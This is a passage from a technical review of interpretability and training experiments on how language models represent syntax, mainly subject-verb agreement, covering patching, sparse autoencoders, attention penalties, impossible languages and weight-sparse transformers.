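On average, adding the direction made the model favour plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it made the model favour singular verbs after plural subjects. In one example, the ten most probable words included the singular "era", "es" and "fue" before the change and the plural "son" and "eran" after it, while most of the other words stayed the same. Spanish therefore shares this signal with English, although it also relies on some neurons in a later layer that promote plural verbs mainly in languages other than English.

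Two other Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, each also had one head that played this role. In the smaller one, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular subjects.

These interventions are good evidence that Gemma uses a number signal that researchers can find and read, but they don't establish how much of its agreement behaviour depends on that signal. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the multiplier α by testing values on separate sentences. They report average changes in preference, so we can't tell how many individual sentences flipped. They also didn't test whether the head and neurons they identified could produce agreement without the rest of the model.

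### The same heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). In the contrasts they tested, present-tense verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages and stay the same in four. English is in between because it adds an ending only in the third person singular.

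Gidi and colleagues prompted the model to conjugate a verb in the present tense, giving it the infinitive and a pronoun and leaving it to complete the verb. They patched one head at a time and measured how much of the difference between the two runs this restored (a third, in our example). They then checked whether the same heads in a model mattered in different languages.

The pattern of important heads was more similar between two conjugating languages than between a conjugating and a non-conjugating one. English resembled the conjugating languages more closely when the prompt needed a third-person singular verb. Since the language is English either way, this suggests that the overlap depends at least partly on the grammatical task.

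The important heads also put more of their attention on the pronoun in conjugating languages (29% on average) than in non-conjugating ones (18%). For heads that were important in two conjugating languages, Gidi and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.93 in how they divided their attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. But most attention goes to "everything else", so any two such profiles tend to look alike. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the paper presents as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

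The prompts test verb endings more than syntax. The pronoun comes directly before the verb, with no noun such as "cabinets" in between, so a model could succeed by matching the verb to the previous word. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to natural sentences. They also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their main comparison ignores whether a head helped or hindered the correct form, so a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in another language would count as shared.

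### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are awkward units for describing grammar, because many of them respond to several unrelated things, perhaps as a result of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the individual features. It rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of directions vᵢ from a large learned set, each with a strength fᵢ, plus a constant b and an error ε:

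h = b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

Its training objective has two parts:

minimise ‖ε‖ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives simpler descriptions with larger errors. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers label them afterwards by looking at the texts in which each feature is active and the words it makes more probable.

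Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model whose hidden states have 512 numbers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features, or 32,768, but still failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance.

The penalty can also distort the features. Suppose the hidden state for "keys" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for plural and one for "key", each with strength 1. Describing it with those two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "keys" feature, pointing halfway between them, reproduces the same hidden state with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the "keys" feature, and the plural feature can stay at zero for a word that is plainly plural. Researchers call this absorption. Switching off the plural feature to test whether the model uses number would then leave the plural information in "keys" intact.

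In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one general feature, for example plural animals and plural tools instead of plural nouns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists splitting and absorption among the known failures of autoencoders, along with features that change when training uses a different random seed. Autoencoders also find only features that lie along linear directions. According to the 2026 survey of language abilities, they do not consistently outperform simpler methods in practical tasks.

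### Building a circuit from features

Marks and colleagues used their autoencoders to look for circuits. They treated each feature and each autoencoder's error, at every word position, as a separate part of the model. They used the gradient method to estimate each part's effect on the verb, and kept the parts whose effect exceeded a threshold. They then estimated which of these parts influenced one another, and kept the strongest connections.

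To check a circuit C, they fixed everything outside it at its average value over the dataset and measured the preference m for the correct verb:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone produces the full preference.

Marks and colleagues tested four kinds of agreement, including sentences like ours, where a phrase such as "near the cars" separates the subject from the verb. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These counts include only parts from layer 2 upwards, because the lowest layers mostly handle specific words. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

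The comparison with neurons is not quite fair, as they point out, because a single unreadable "error" in a circuit can contain everything the autoencoder failed to describe in a hidden state. Removing the errors from the main hidden states severely disrupted the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also challenges the idea that circuits made of neurons have to be large.

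Marks and colleagues labelled the circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…" by hand, setting a high threshold that kept it to a manageable 86 parts. Some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, just before the main verb. This circuit overlapped considerably with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", so Pythia appears to handle both constructions in much the same way, using a procedure a linguist would recognise.

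But the circuit that people could read and label has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference. The larger circuits account for more, but at some point they become too large for anyone to check every part by hand.

Marks and colleagues also tested, in a task outside grammar, whether labels like these are reliable enough to act on. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to guess the profession. A person inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. After the researchers switched those off, accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the subject's gender fell from 87% to 54%. Removing those features would not have had this effect unless the labels were largely right.

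### More than one circuit for the same job

Circuits can score much higher when measured by accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using sentences with common or rare nouns. On average, the circuits kept 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model, and the worst circuit kept 80.9%.

These figures are consistent with the 0.21 for Pythia because accuracy is a more lenient measure. Suppose the full model favours "rusts" by 8 to 1 and a circuit favours it by 1.5 to 1. The circuit still favours the right verb, so its accuracy is unaffected, but m falls from 2.08 to 0.41. If m(∅) is zero, the faithfulness is about 0.2.

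The circuits for common and rare nouns contained different connections, but probably not because of noun frequency, since circuits from two random samples of equally common nouns differed about as much. A diagram of a model's agreement circuit may therefore show only one of several sets of connections that can produce agreement, and another sample of sentences would have produced a different diagram. One response is to train models to be easier to read, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

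### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and other concepts in more than one language. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer and used attribution patching to find the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced the probe.

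Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

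This intervention measures only the effect on a probe, so it shows that the probes relied on shared features but not whether Llama does. To test Llama itself, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a chosen value. This often changed the translation as intended, for example from singular to plural, and usually left other grammatical properties alone. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough. Some features with a strong effect on the probe also had no comparable effect on the translation. Elazar and colleagues had found the same gap between encoding and use in BERT.

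The researchers may also have used feature values that don't occur in ordinary text. They set each feature to a multiple of its highest observed value, using whichever multiple worked best. Extreme values sometimes made the model repeat the same word indefinitely. If a feature never exceeds 5 in ordinary text and the translation changes only at 15, the experiment shows that the feature can control number, but not that the model controls number this way when the feature is at 3.

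Patching is less vulnerable to this objection because each value it copies comes from a real sentence, even if the combination is artificial. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's evidence is therefore stronger, since they found the attention head by patching and only afterwards tested its direction with a multiplier. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a mechanism that passes both tests is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

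### Beyond agreement

Agreement is convenient for interventions because changing one word changes the subject's number, and one other word shows the effect. A filler–gap dependency is harder to isolate. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is the object of "find", so no object follows the verb, whereas "Brett knew that many waiters find" needs one. An experimenter could copy hidden states from the first opening to the second and measure whether the model becomes less likely to continue with an object. But the two openings also differ in meaning, and because an object can begin with many different words, the experimenter can't simply compare two words, such as "rusts" and "rust".

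Graichen and colleagues found very little research up to July 2025 on filler–gap dependencies, binding or ellipsis, and few studies of the mechanisms behind them. The clearest circuits are therefore for agreement, which models handle especially well, so we can't assume the rest of grammar is equally readable.

Their review classes 140 papers as mechanistic, and 79% of these report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. That figure relies on researchers' judgements of their own evidence. The review also counts a paper as mechanistic if it studies a model's internal workings in any way, including by observation alone. Even in this group, behavioural tests and probes were the two most common methods. Only 19% of all the studies in the review used interventions, so the 79% mostly reflects how often researchers found grammar inside a model and is much weaker evidence of how often the model used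 it.

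## Training experiments: changing the objective, the data or the architecture

Patching and erasure are applied to a model that has finished training, so they cannot show whether it needed grammatical structure to learn. A structure that formed early might have lost its purpose while other parts of the model came to depend on it. Removing it would then damage the model, even if a model that never had it would have worked just as well. To rule this out, researchers have to change the training and examine the resulting model.

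### Rewarding and penalising attention to syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, retrained BERT with one extra term in its loss. The term concerns syntactic attention structure, the tendency of some attention heads to link words that are linked in the dependency tree. In an ordinary BERT, one head might connect nouns with their adjectives and another verbs with their objects.

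For two linked words i and j, the experimenters take the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives from i to j, and add the largest weight from j to i:

γ(i, j) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

The new loss is the ordinary loss for masked words plus the sum of these scores over every dependency link in the text:

L = L(masked words) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the syntactic links between words. Suppose that in "The key to the cabinets rusts", some head at "rusts" puts 0.6 of its attention on "key", and some head at "key" puts 0.3 on "rusts", so γ is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. With λ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for suppression, this link adds 0.0009 to the loss, which the model can avoid by attending to other words.

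Chen and colleagues measured the structure with the unlabelled attachment score (UAS). For each type of link, they chose the attention head that identified it best, then guessed that each word depends on the word with which it shares the largest attention weight in that head. UAS is the proportion of correct guesses. It resembles the UUAS of a structural probe but is computed directly from the attention weights.

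The researchers trained three models for each setting on Wikipedia and a collection of books, using a different random starting point (seed) for each model. They analysed only the first 300,000 steps because longer runs often became unstable.

### Structure first, grammatical behaviour second

In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps with all three seeds. UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply slightly later, while the loss was still falling.

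To date these events, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply:

onset = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. If UAS rises by 0.01 in the 5,000 steps before t and by 0.15 in the 5,000 steps after it, the value at t is 0.14. The structure onset is the sharpest bend in UAS, and the capabilities onset is the sharpest bend in BLiMP accuracy.

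Accuracy can jump even when a model improves gradually, because a pair counts as wrong until the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the other one. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with scores that change continuously, such as the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, and still found the sharp bends.

The order of events suggests that grammatical behaviour depends on the attention structure, but another change in the model might have caused both. The extra term in the loss is a way to test this.

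### What the reward and the penalty did

The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the model gets some further training on each one.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
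| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Permanent suppression kept BLiMP accuracy low, and neither onset clearly appeared. At 300,000 steps the suppressed models scored 0.62. After correcting for guessing, this means they reliably judged 24% of the pairs, compared with 50% for the ordinary models. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar.

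The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three seeds. The standard error of each BLiMP score at 300,000 steps is 0.05, so the difference of 0.13 is less than twice its standard error. The timing is better evidence, because Chen and colleagues could move the structure onset by changing when they applied the penalty, and the capabilities onset always came after the structure onset.

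A more serious doubt is whether the penalty affected only syntax. Words often depend on their neighbours, as "The" does on "key", so penalising attention between linked words also partly penalises attention to nearby words. The suppressed models did attend much less to nearby words, and a model that has trouble using the previous word might do badly on BLiMP for reasons unrelated to syntactic structure. The paper acknowledges that something closely associated with syntactic attention could be responsible. Training a second set of models with a penalty on attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help distinguish the two explanations.

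Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training worsened loss and GLUE scores but not grammar. At 100,000 steps, the loss of 2.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 10.9, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary models, and GLUE was 15 points lower. BLiMP accuracy was no worse, and at 300,000 steps it was slightly higher than that of the ordinary models. A developer choosing between these models by loss or GLUE would therefore reject the model trained towards readable attention, even though its grammar was no worse.

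Chen and colleagues also compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seeds. UAS did not correlate with either loss or BLiMP accuracy. The lack of correlation is compatible with the suppression result if a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains little from more. In the models rewarded throughout, BLiMP accuracy did start rising sharply before UAS had levelled off. Such a threshold might also help explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that UUAS predicted so little about grammatical behaviour in finished models.

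### Why a short suppression helped

Penalising syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. At 100,000 steps these models had a slightly lower loss than models trained without the penalty, 1.75 against 1.77. By 300,000 steps the losses were equal, and the remaining differences in quality were not statistically significant.

Longer suppression harmed the models. The permanently suppressed models improved sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than the main drop in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies on the wider context instead of nearby syntax. A model might guess a masked "rusts" from words like "iron" and "damp" elsewhere in the passage, without working out what the subject is. As evidence, they found that the suppressed models first improved at predicting words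 from long stretches of text, and only later from short ones. Models did worst when the penalty ended during this transition. If the penalty ended well after the transition, the spike in UAS never occurred.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions before complicated ones. A simple solution that works early on can shape what the model learns later and keep it from finding a better one. In their view, syntactic attention is such a solution, and people can read it because it is simple. They also suggest that structure resembling an expert's model of syntax can be a disadvantage, even when the model learns it on its own.

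There is only slight evidence that this is generally true. If it were, better training would tend to remove what interpretability researchers are looking for. Suppressing syntactic attention early in training lowered perplexity by about 2% at best, and the gain had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The models that did much worse were under constant pressure to attend to syntax, which ordinary models are not, so a smaller amount of syntactic attention may still be useful. These results also come from BERT rather than a left-to-right model, although researchers have since suppressed the same structure in small GPT-2 models.

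### Hierarchy or word order

Sometimes the training data fit two rules equally well. Suppose a model's training text contains sentences like "The key to the cabinet rusts" and "The keys to the cabinets rust", but none where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. "Agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" then always predict the same verb. The first rule is hierarchical, because it depends on the sentence's syntactic tree, and the second is linear, because it depends on word order. Models that learned different rules could have the same loss and would differ only on new sentences such as "The key to the cabinets rusts".

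Murty and colleagues tested ambiguous data of this kind in 2023. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Transformers trained as language models eventually made an abrupt switch to the hierarchical rule, although simplicity bias might lead us to expect the linear one. Chen and colleagues also cite other studies in which grammatical preferences developed late. Choshen and colleagues found that models behave like n-gram models on BLiMP early in training and only later diverge from them. Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa needed a lot of training before it preferred linguistic generalisations to surface ones.

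The loss cannot explain the switch in Murty and colleagues' experiment if both rules predict the training data equally well, so something about the architecture or the training algorithm must eventually favour hierarchy. This may be because a single rule about subjects is simpler overall than a collection of surface patterns, even though it takes longer to find. If so, simplicity bias would work against hierarchical grammar early in training and favour it later.

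Ordinary English is less ambiguous than these artificial datasets. It contains some attractors, so a model trained on real text has a slightly higher loss if it makes verbs agree with the nearest noun.

### Languages that people could not learn

In 2024, Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky and colleagues' claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They altered English text in unnatural ways and trained small GPT-2 models on the results. Models trained on ordinary English learned more efficiently than those trained on the altered text.

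Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with larger models. They used about 10 million words of BabyLM, a collection of text that resembles what an English-speaking child might hear or read, and altered it in several ways:

- In the even-odd shuffle, every second word moves to the end, so our sentence becomes "The to cabinets key the rusts".
- In the fixed shuffle, all sentences of the same length are scrambled in the same way.
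- In the random shuffle, every sentence is scrambled differently.
- In partial reversal, the words after a randomly placed marker appear in reverse order.
- In the hop language, a marker for singular or plural comes four words after the verb, instead of immediately after it.

The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on a matching version with normal word order and marker position.

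| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Hop (four words) | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable, because larger models rely less on syntax and more on meaning. But the larger models, Llama and Qwen, had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered text. A model that already knows English has to learn a rule for rearranging it, which is a different task from learning a scrambled language from scratch.

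Model size alone explains little of the improvement. Qwen2.5 0.5B has smaller gaps than the 3-billion-parameter Llama in every row. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

Information theory gives another reason for the gaps to shrink as models improve. Anyone who knows the rule can undo a fixed shuffle or a reversal, so the altered text has the same entropy as the original. A perfect predictor would therefore show no gap, whether or not it used meaning. Random shuffling adds unpredictability that no model can remove, so that gap remains even as models improve.

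The absolute perplexities are also hard to explain. Ten different tokens can appear in 10! orders, so even a model that knew which ten were coming, but not their order, would have a perplexity of (10!)^(1/10), or about 4.5. Qwen2.5 14B also had to predict the words themselves, yet it reportedly had a perplexity of 3.44 on randomly shuffled text. Very short sentences might partly explain the low figure, or the average may include tokens that are trivial to predict. Either would make comparisons between model families less reliable.

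The evidence for a shift from syntax to meaning has a similar problem. Jia and colleagues switched off parts of individual layers and found that perplexity rose less in larger models. But if GPT-2 starts at a perplexity of 23 and Qwen at 2.5, a 10% rise adds 2.3 for GPT-2 and only 0.25 for Qwen. Larger models also have more layers, so switching off part of one may have less effect.

Small models seem to learn ordinary English more easily than many of these alternatives, contrary to what Chomsky and colleagues expected. Larger models can adapt to unnatural rules after extensive training on natural text. Neither result shows how a model represents the rules or whether a person could read them.

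### Writing the parse into the training text

Researchers can also give a model grammar directly. Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, trained models to write the parse along with the words. In a simplified version of their format, which describes phrases instead of dependency links, our sentence would be:

(S (NP (NP The key) (PP to (NP the cabinets))) (VP rusts))

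NP, PP and VP stand for noun phrase, prepositional phrase and verb phrase. The model predicts each bracket and word from everything before it. When it reaches "rusts", it has already marked "The key to the cabinets" as one noun phrase.

Such a model gives a probability to a sentence W together with a parse Y. The probability of the sentence alone is the sum over all possible parses:

p(W) = Σ p(Y, W), summed over all Y

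A sentence has far too many possible parses to add up, so Qian and colleagues kept only the most promising ones at each step through the sentence. In another version, they restricted two attention heads in every layer, one to the phrase in progress and the other to what came before that phrase.

Qian and colleagues trained all the models from scratch on up to 46 million tokens of news text, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. An automatic parser provided the trees. They tested the models on a tenth of BLiMP and on SyntaxGym, a set of tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations of a sentence.

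In *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, Yoshida and Oseki (2022) built a model that replaces the separate vectors for a phrase with a single new one whenever it closes the phrase. After "The key to the cabinets", the model can attend to one vector for the whole noun phrase but no longer to "key" or "cabinets" individually. They compared this design with others of almost the same size, about 16.6 million parameters, trained on the same news collection.

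| Model | Qian and colleagues: SyntaxGym | Qian and colleagues: BLiMP sample | Yoshida and Oseki: SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 66.5% | 70.8% | 48.1% |
| With parses | 72.3% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| With parses and restricted attention | 74.8% | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| With parses and single-vector phrases | – | – | 83.8% |
| Original GPT-2, smallest version | 80.8% | 82.7% | – |

Adding parses raised the scores in both studies, but restricting attention raised them in one and lowered them in the other. Yoshida and Oseki suggest that the attention results may differ because they restricted two of four heads, while the earlier study restricted two of twelve. Their single-vector model did better on SyntaxGym than the original GPT-2, which had seven times as many parameters and 250 times as much training data.

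In Qian and colleagues' experiments, models with parses did better than the others on subject-verb agreement and negative polarity items but worse on binding. Training a model to predict pieces of the parse as a side task takes less computation, but it helped only slightly.

Models trained on the same amount of text had very similar perplexities but considerably different grammar scores. We would expect this if hard grammatical choices are too rare to affect perplexity much. However, the perplexities are only roughly comparable, because Qian and colleagues calculated the parsing models' perplexity using only the correct parse instead of summing over several.

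These models partly solve the interpretability problem by outputting a parse that anyone can read. But a model could output the correct brackets and still choose "rusts" by some other method. An experimenter would have to alter the brackets to find out whether the model uses them. In Yoshida and Oseki's design, the parse constrains the computation more directly, because it determines which vectors the model can attend to. However, the single vector for "The key to the cabinets" must encode that the phrase is singular, and reading that information requires a further probe.

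Readable parses require parsed training text, longer sequences, and a search over parses to calculate the probability of a sentence. The original GPT-2 reached similar scores without any of these by training on much more text.

### Setting most weights to zero

Another approach leaves the data alone and forces the model to use few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes Transformers that a team at OpenAI trained with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a researcher to trace. Sparsity also restricts the freedom to rotate hidden states, because a rotation would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

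The models learned from Python code, not English. The team tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach a given accuracy when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with comparable loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

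In the quotation-mark task, as in agreement, an early token determines a later one across the text in between. The model solves it with two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and the other records whether they are single or double. At the end of the quoted text, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. The complete diagram has 12 parts and 9 connections.

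Another task is closer to syntax trees. Python lists can contain other lists, and the model has to predict whether one or two closing brackets come next. The sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and uses a high average as a sign of nesting, whereas a parser would keep track of which brackets are still open.

This method should fail on long lists. If a simple list has one opening bracket in 10 tokens, the average is 0.1. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so it would look less nested. The team predicted this weakness from the readable circuit, which uses a shortcut rather than a grammar, and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

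For a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model can make up for this, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The team does not expect sparse models to match the most capable ones, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

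They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with translators, called bridges, that convert its hidden states into those of an existing model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. These results are preliminary, but they suggest a way to study a model without replacing it.

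### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict when a weight matters across a model's usual text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a rule describing those places, such as "the current token is a digit".

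To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply. The score combines the two:

score = min(repair where the rule applies, 1 − repair elsewhere)

If the first repairs 80% of the damage and the second 10%, the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A weight passed if it scored at least 0.75 and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes descriptions too broad to be informative.

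The table shows how many nonzero weights passed on one new sample of text, and how many passed a stricter test over ten samples.

| Model | Training text | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori sparse model | Simple English stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori ordinary model | Simple English stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Mixed text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

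The two Drori models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is the best evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models were still not explained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation is true only if every zero weight counts as explained.

The rules have little to do with syntax. Most only check for certain tokens, and some check a neighbouring word, for example whether it ends in "-ed". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no rules that tracked something across a passage. A rule for verb agreement after "The key to the cabinets" would have to track the number of "key". Their method can't easily express such rules, so a weight that carried the subject's number to the verb might have counted as uninterpretable. Neither they nor the OpenAI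 team tested the sparse models on subject-verb agreement.

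## Comparisons across models: does a better score bring more human-like grammar?

Most developers don't add parses to their training text or penalise attention heads. They train several models and keep the ones with the best scores. If models with better scores also have better grammar, this selection improves grammar without anyone aiming for it. Qian and colleagues' parsing experiments gave a reason to doubt that better scores go with better grammar, because their models had similar perplexities but quite different grammar scores. Comparisons across many models can test the relationship more widely.

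### Perplexity and 34 tests of syntax

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compared five types of model, each trained separately on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news text. Two were a 5-gram model and GPT-2, a Transformer. Another two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, one of them with a built-in bias towards nested structure. The fifth was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which is trained on parsed sentences and predicts the parse along with the words.

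Their 34 sets of tests, which researchers now run through SyntaxGym, are stricter than BLiMP. Many require several comparisons to come out right at once. One uses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". People tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". The test measures surprisal, the negative log probability of a word in its context:

S(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words)

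To pass, a model must meet three conditions. "Found" must be less surprising to the model when the sentence begins "The child forgotten" than when it begins "The child kicked", because "forgotten" can't be the main verb there. "Found" must also be less surprising when the sentence begins "The child who was kicked" than when it begins "The child kicked". Finally, replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" must reduce the surprise less when "who was" is present, because those words already make the structure clear. Random guessing would pass about 25% of the time.

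On 42 million tokens, the plain LSTM reached a perplexity of 57 and the RNNG 70 (lower is better). A developer choosing by perplexity would have kept the LSTM, but the RNNG did better on syntax. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, a follow-up with the same models, that even the lowest-scoring RNNG beat the highest-scoring LSTM on syntax. The RNNGs trained on 1 million tokens had an average perplexity of 122. Models trained on more text had a larger vocabulary, which raises perplexity, so the LSTM trained on 42 million tokens was the better predictor.

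GPT-2 improved on both measures with more training text. Its perplexity fell from 530 with the least text to 32 with the most, and its syntax score went from the worst of the neural models to the best. For the other neural models, Hu and colleagues found "no simple relationship" between perplexity and syntax score, though their main analysis gives no single correlation. They also used a regression to compare the effects of architecture and data size, and both mattered (p < 0.001). They then removed each in turn and compared the fit by AIC, which balances accuracy against complexity and is better when lower. The AIC was −581 without data size and −574 without architecture. By the usual conversion, exp(7/2), that difference gives odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the regression with architecture over the one with data size.

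The GPT-2 models split words into fragments, using the original GPT-2's vocabulary. In a preliminary check, versions that used whole words still had good perplexities but did much worse on syntax.

How much architecture matters is now mostly a historical question, since nearly all current models are Transformers trained on far more than 42 million tokens. The gap between perplexity and syntactic ability could still matter when a developer compares two Transformers.

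### The same architecture with more text

In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) tested 12 RoBERTa models, three at each of four training set sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words. The table gives each model's UUAS with the structural probe.

| Training text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 57.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
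| 10 million words | 61.5% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| 100 million words | 68.5% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| 1 billion words | 70.8% | 72.9% | 77.2% |

Every tenfold increase in training text made the trees easier to recover. But the first and third models in the bottom row differ by 6.5 points in tree recovery, although their perplexities differ by only 0.09. The difference in recovery is larger than the first model's gain from the last 900 million words.

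Grammatical behaviour was less regular. On Hu and colleagues' tests, two of the models trained on 100 million words were 15 points apart, and the better one outscored all three models trained on ten times as much text. The models trained on the most text scored highest in three of six groups of tests. In a fourth group, which checks whether a model predicts a main clause after an opening like "Because the students did not like the material", models trained on far less text clearly outscored them.

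Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found that, across different amounts of training text, models with lower perplexity tended to do better on syntax. They saw no clear relationship among the three models trained on each amount, but with only three models, even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant. These three also had the lowest perplexity out of 10 or 25 training runs, so their perplexities varied little. The tests also suit RoBERTa poorly because it is bidirectional, like BERT, but had to predict from only the words to the left.

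### Evidence that scale helps

Over a wider range, larger models and models trained on more data tended to score higher on BLiMP in the review by Graichen and colleagues. In their regression on 134 average scores, each additional billion training tokens added 0.002 percentage points, so an extra trillion would add about 2 percentage points. This straight-line estimate probably understates the early gains, because scores in their plots rise roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. Going from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion should therefore help about as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion.

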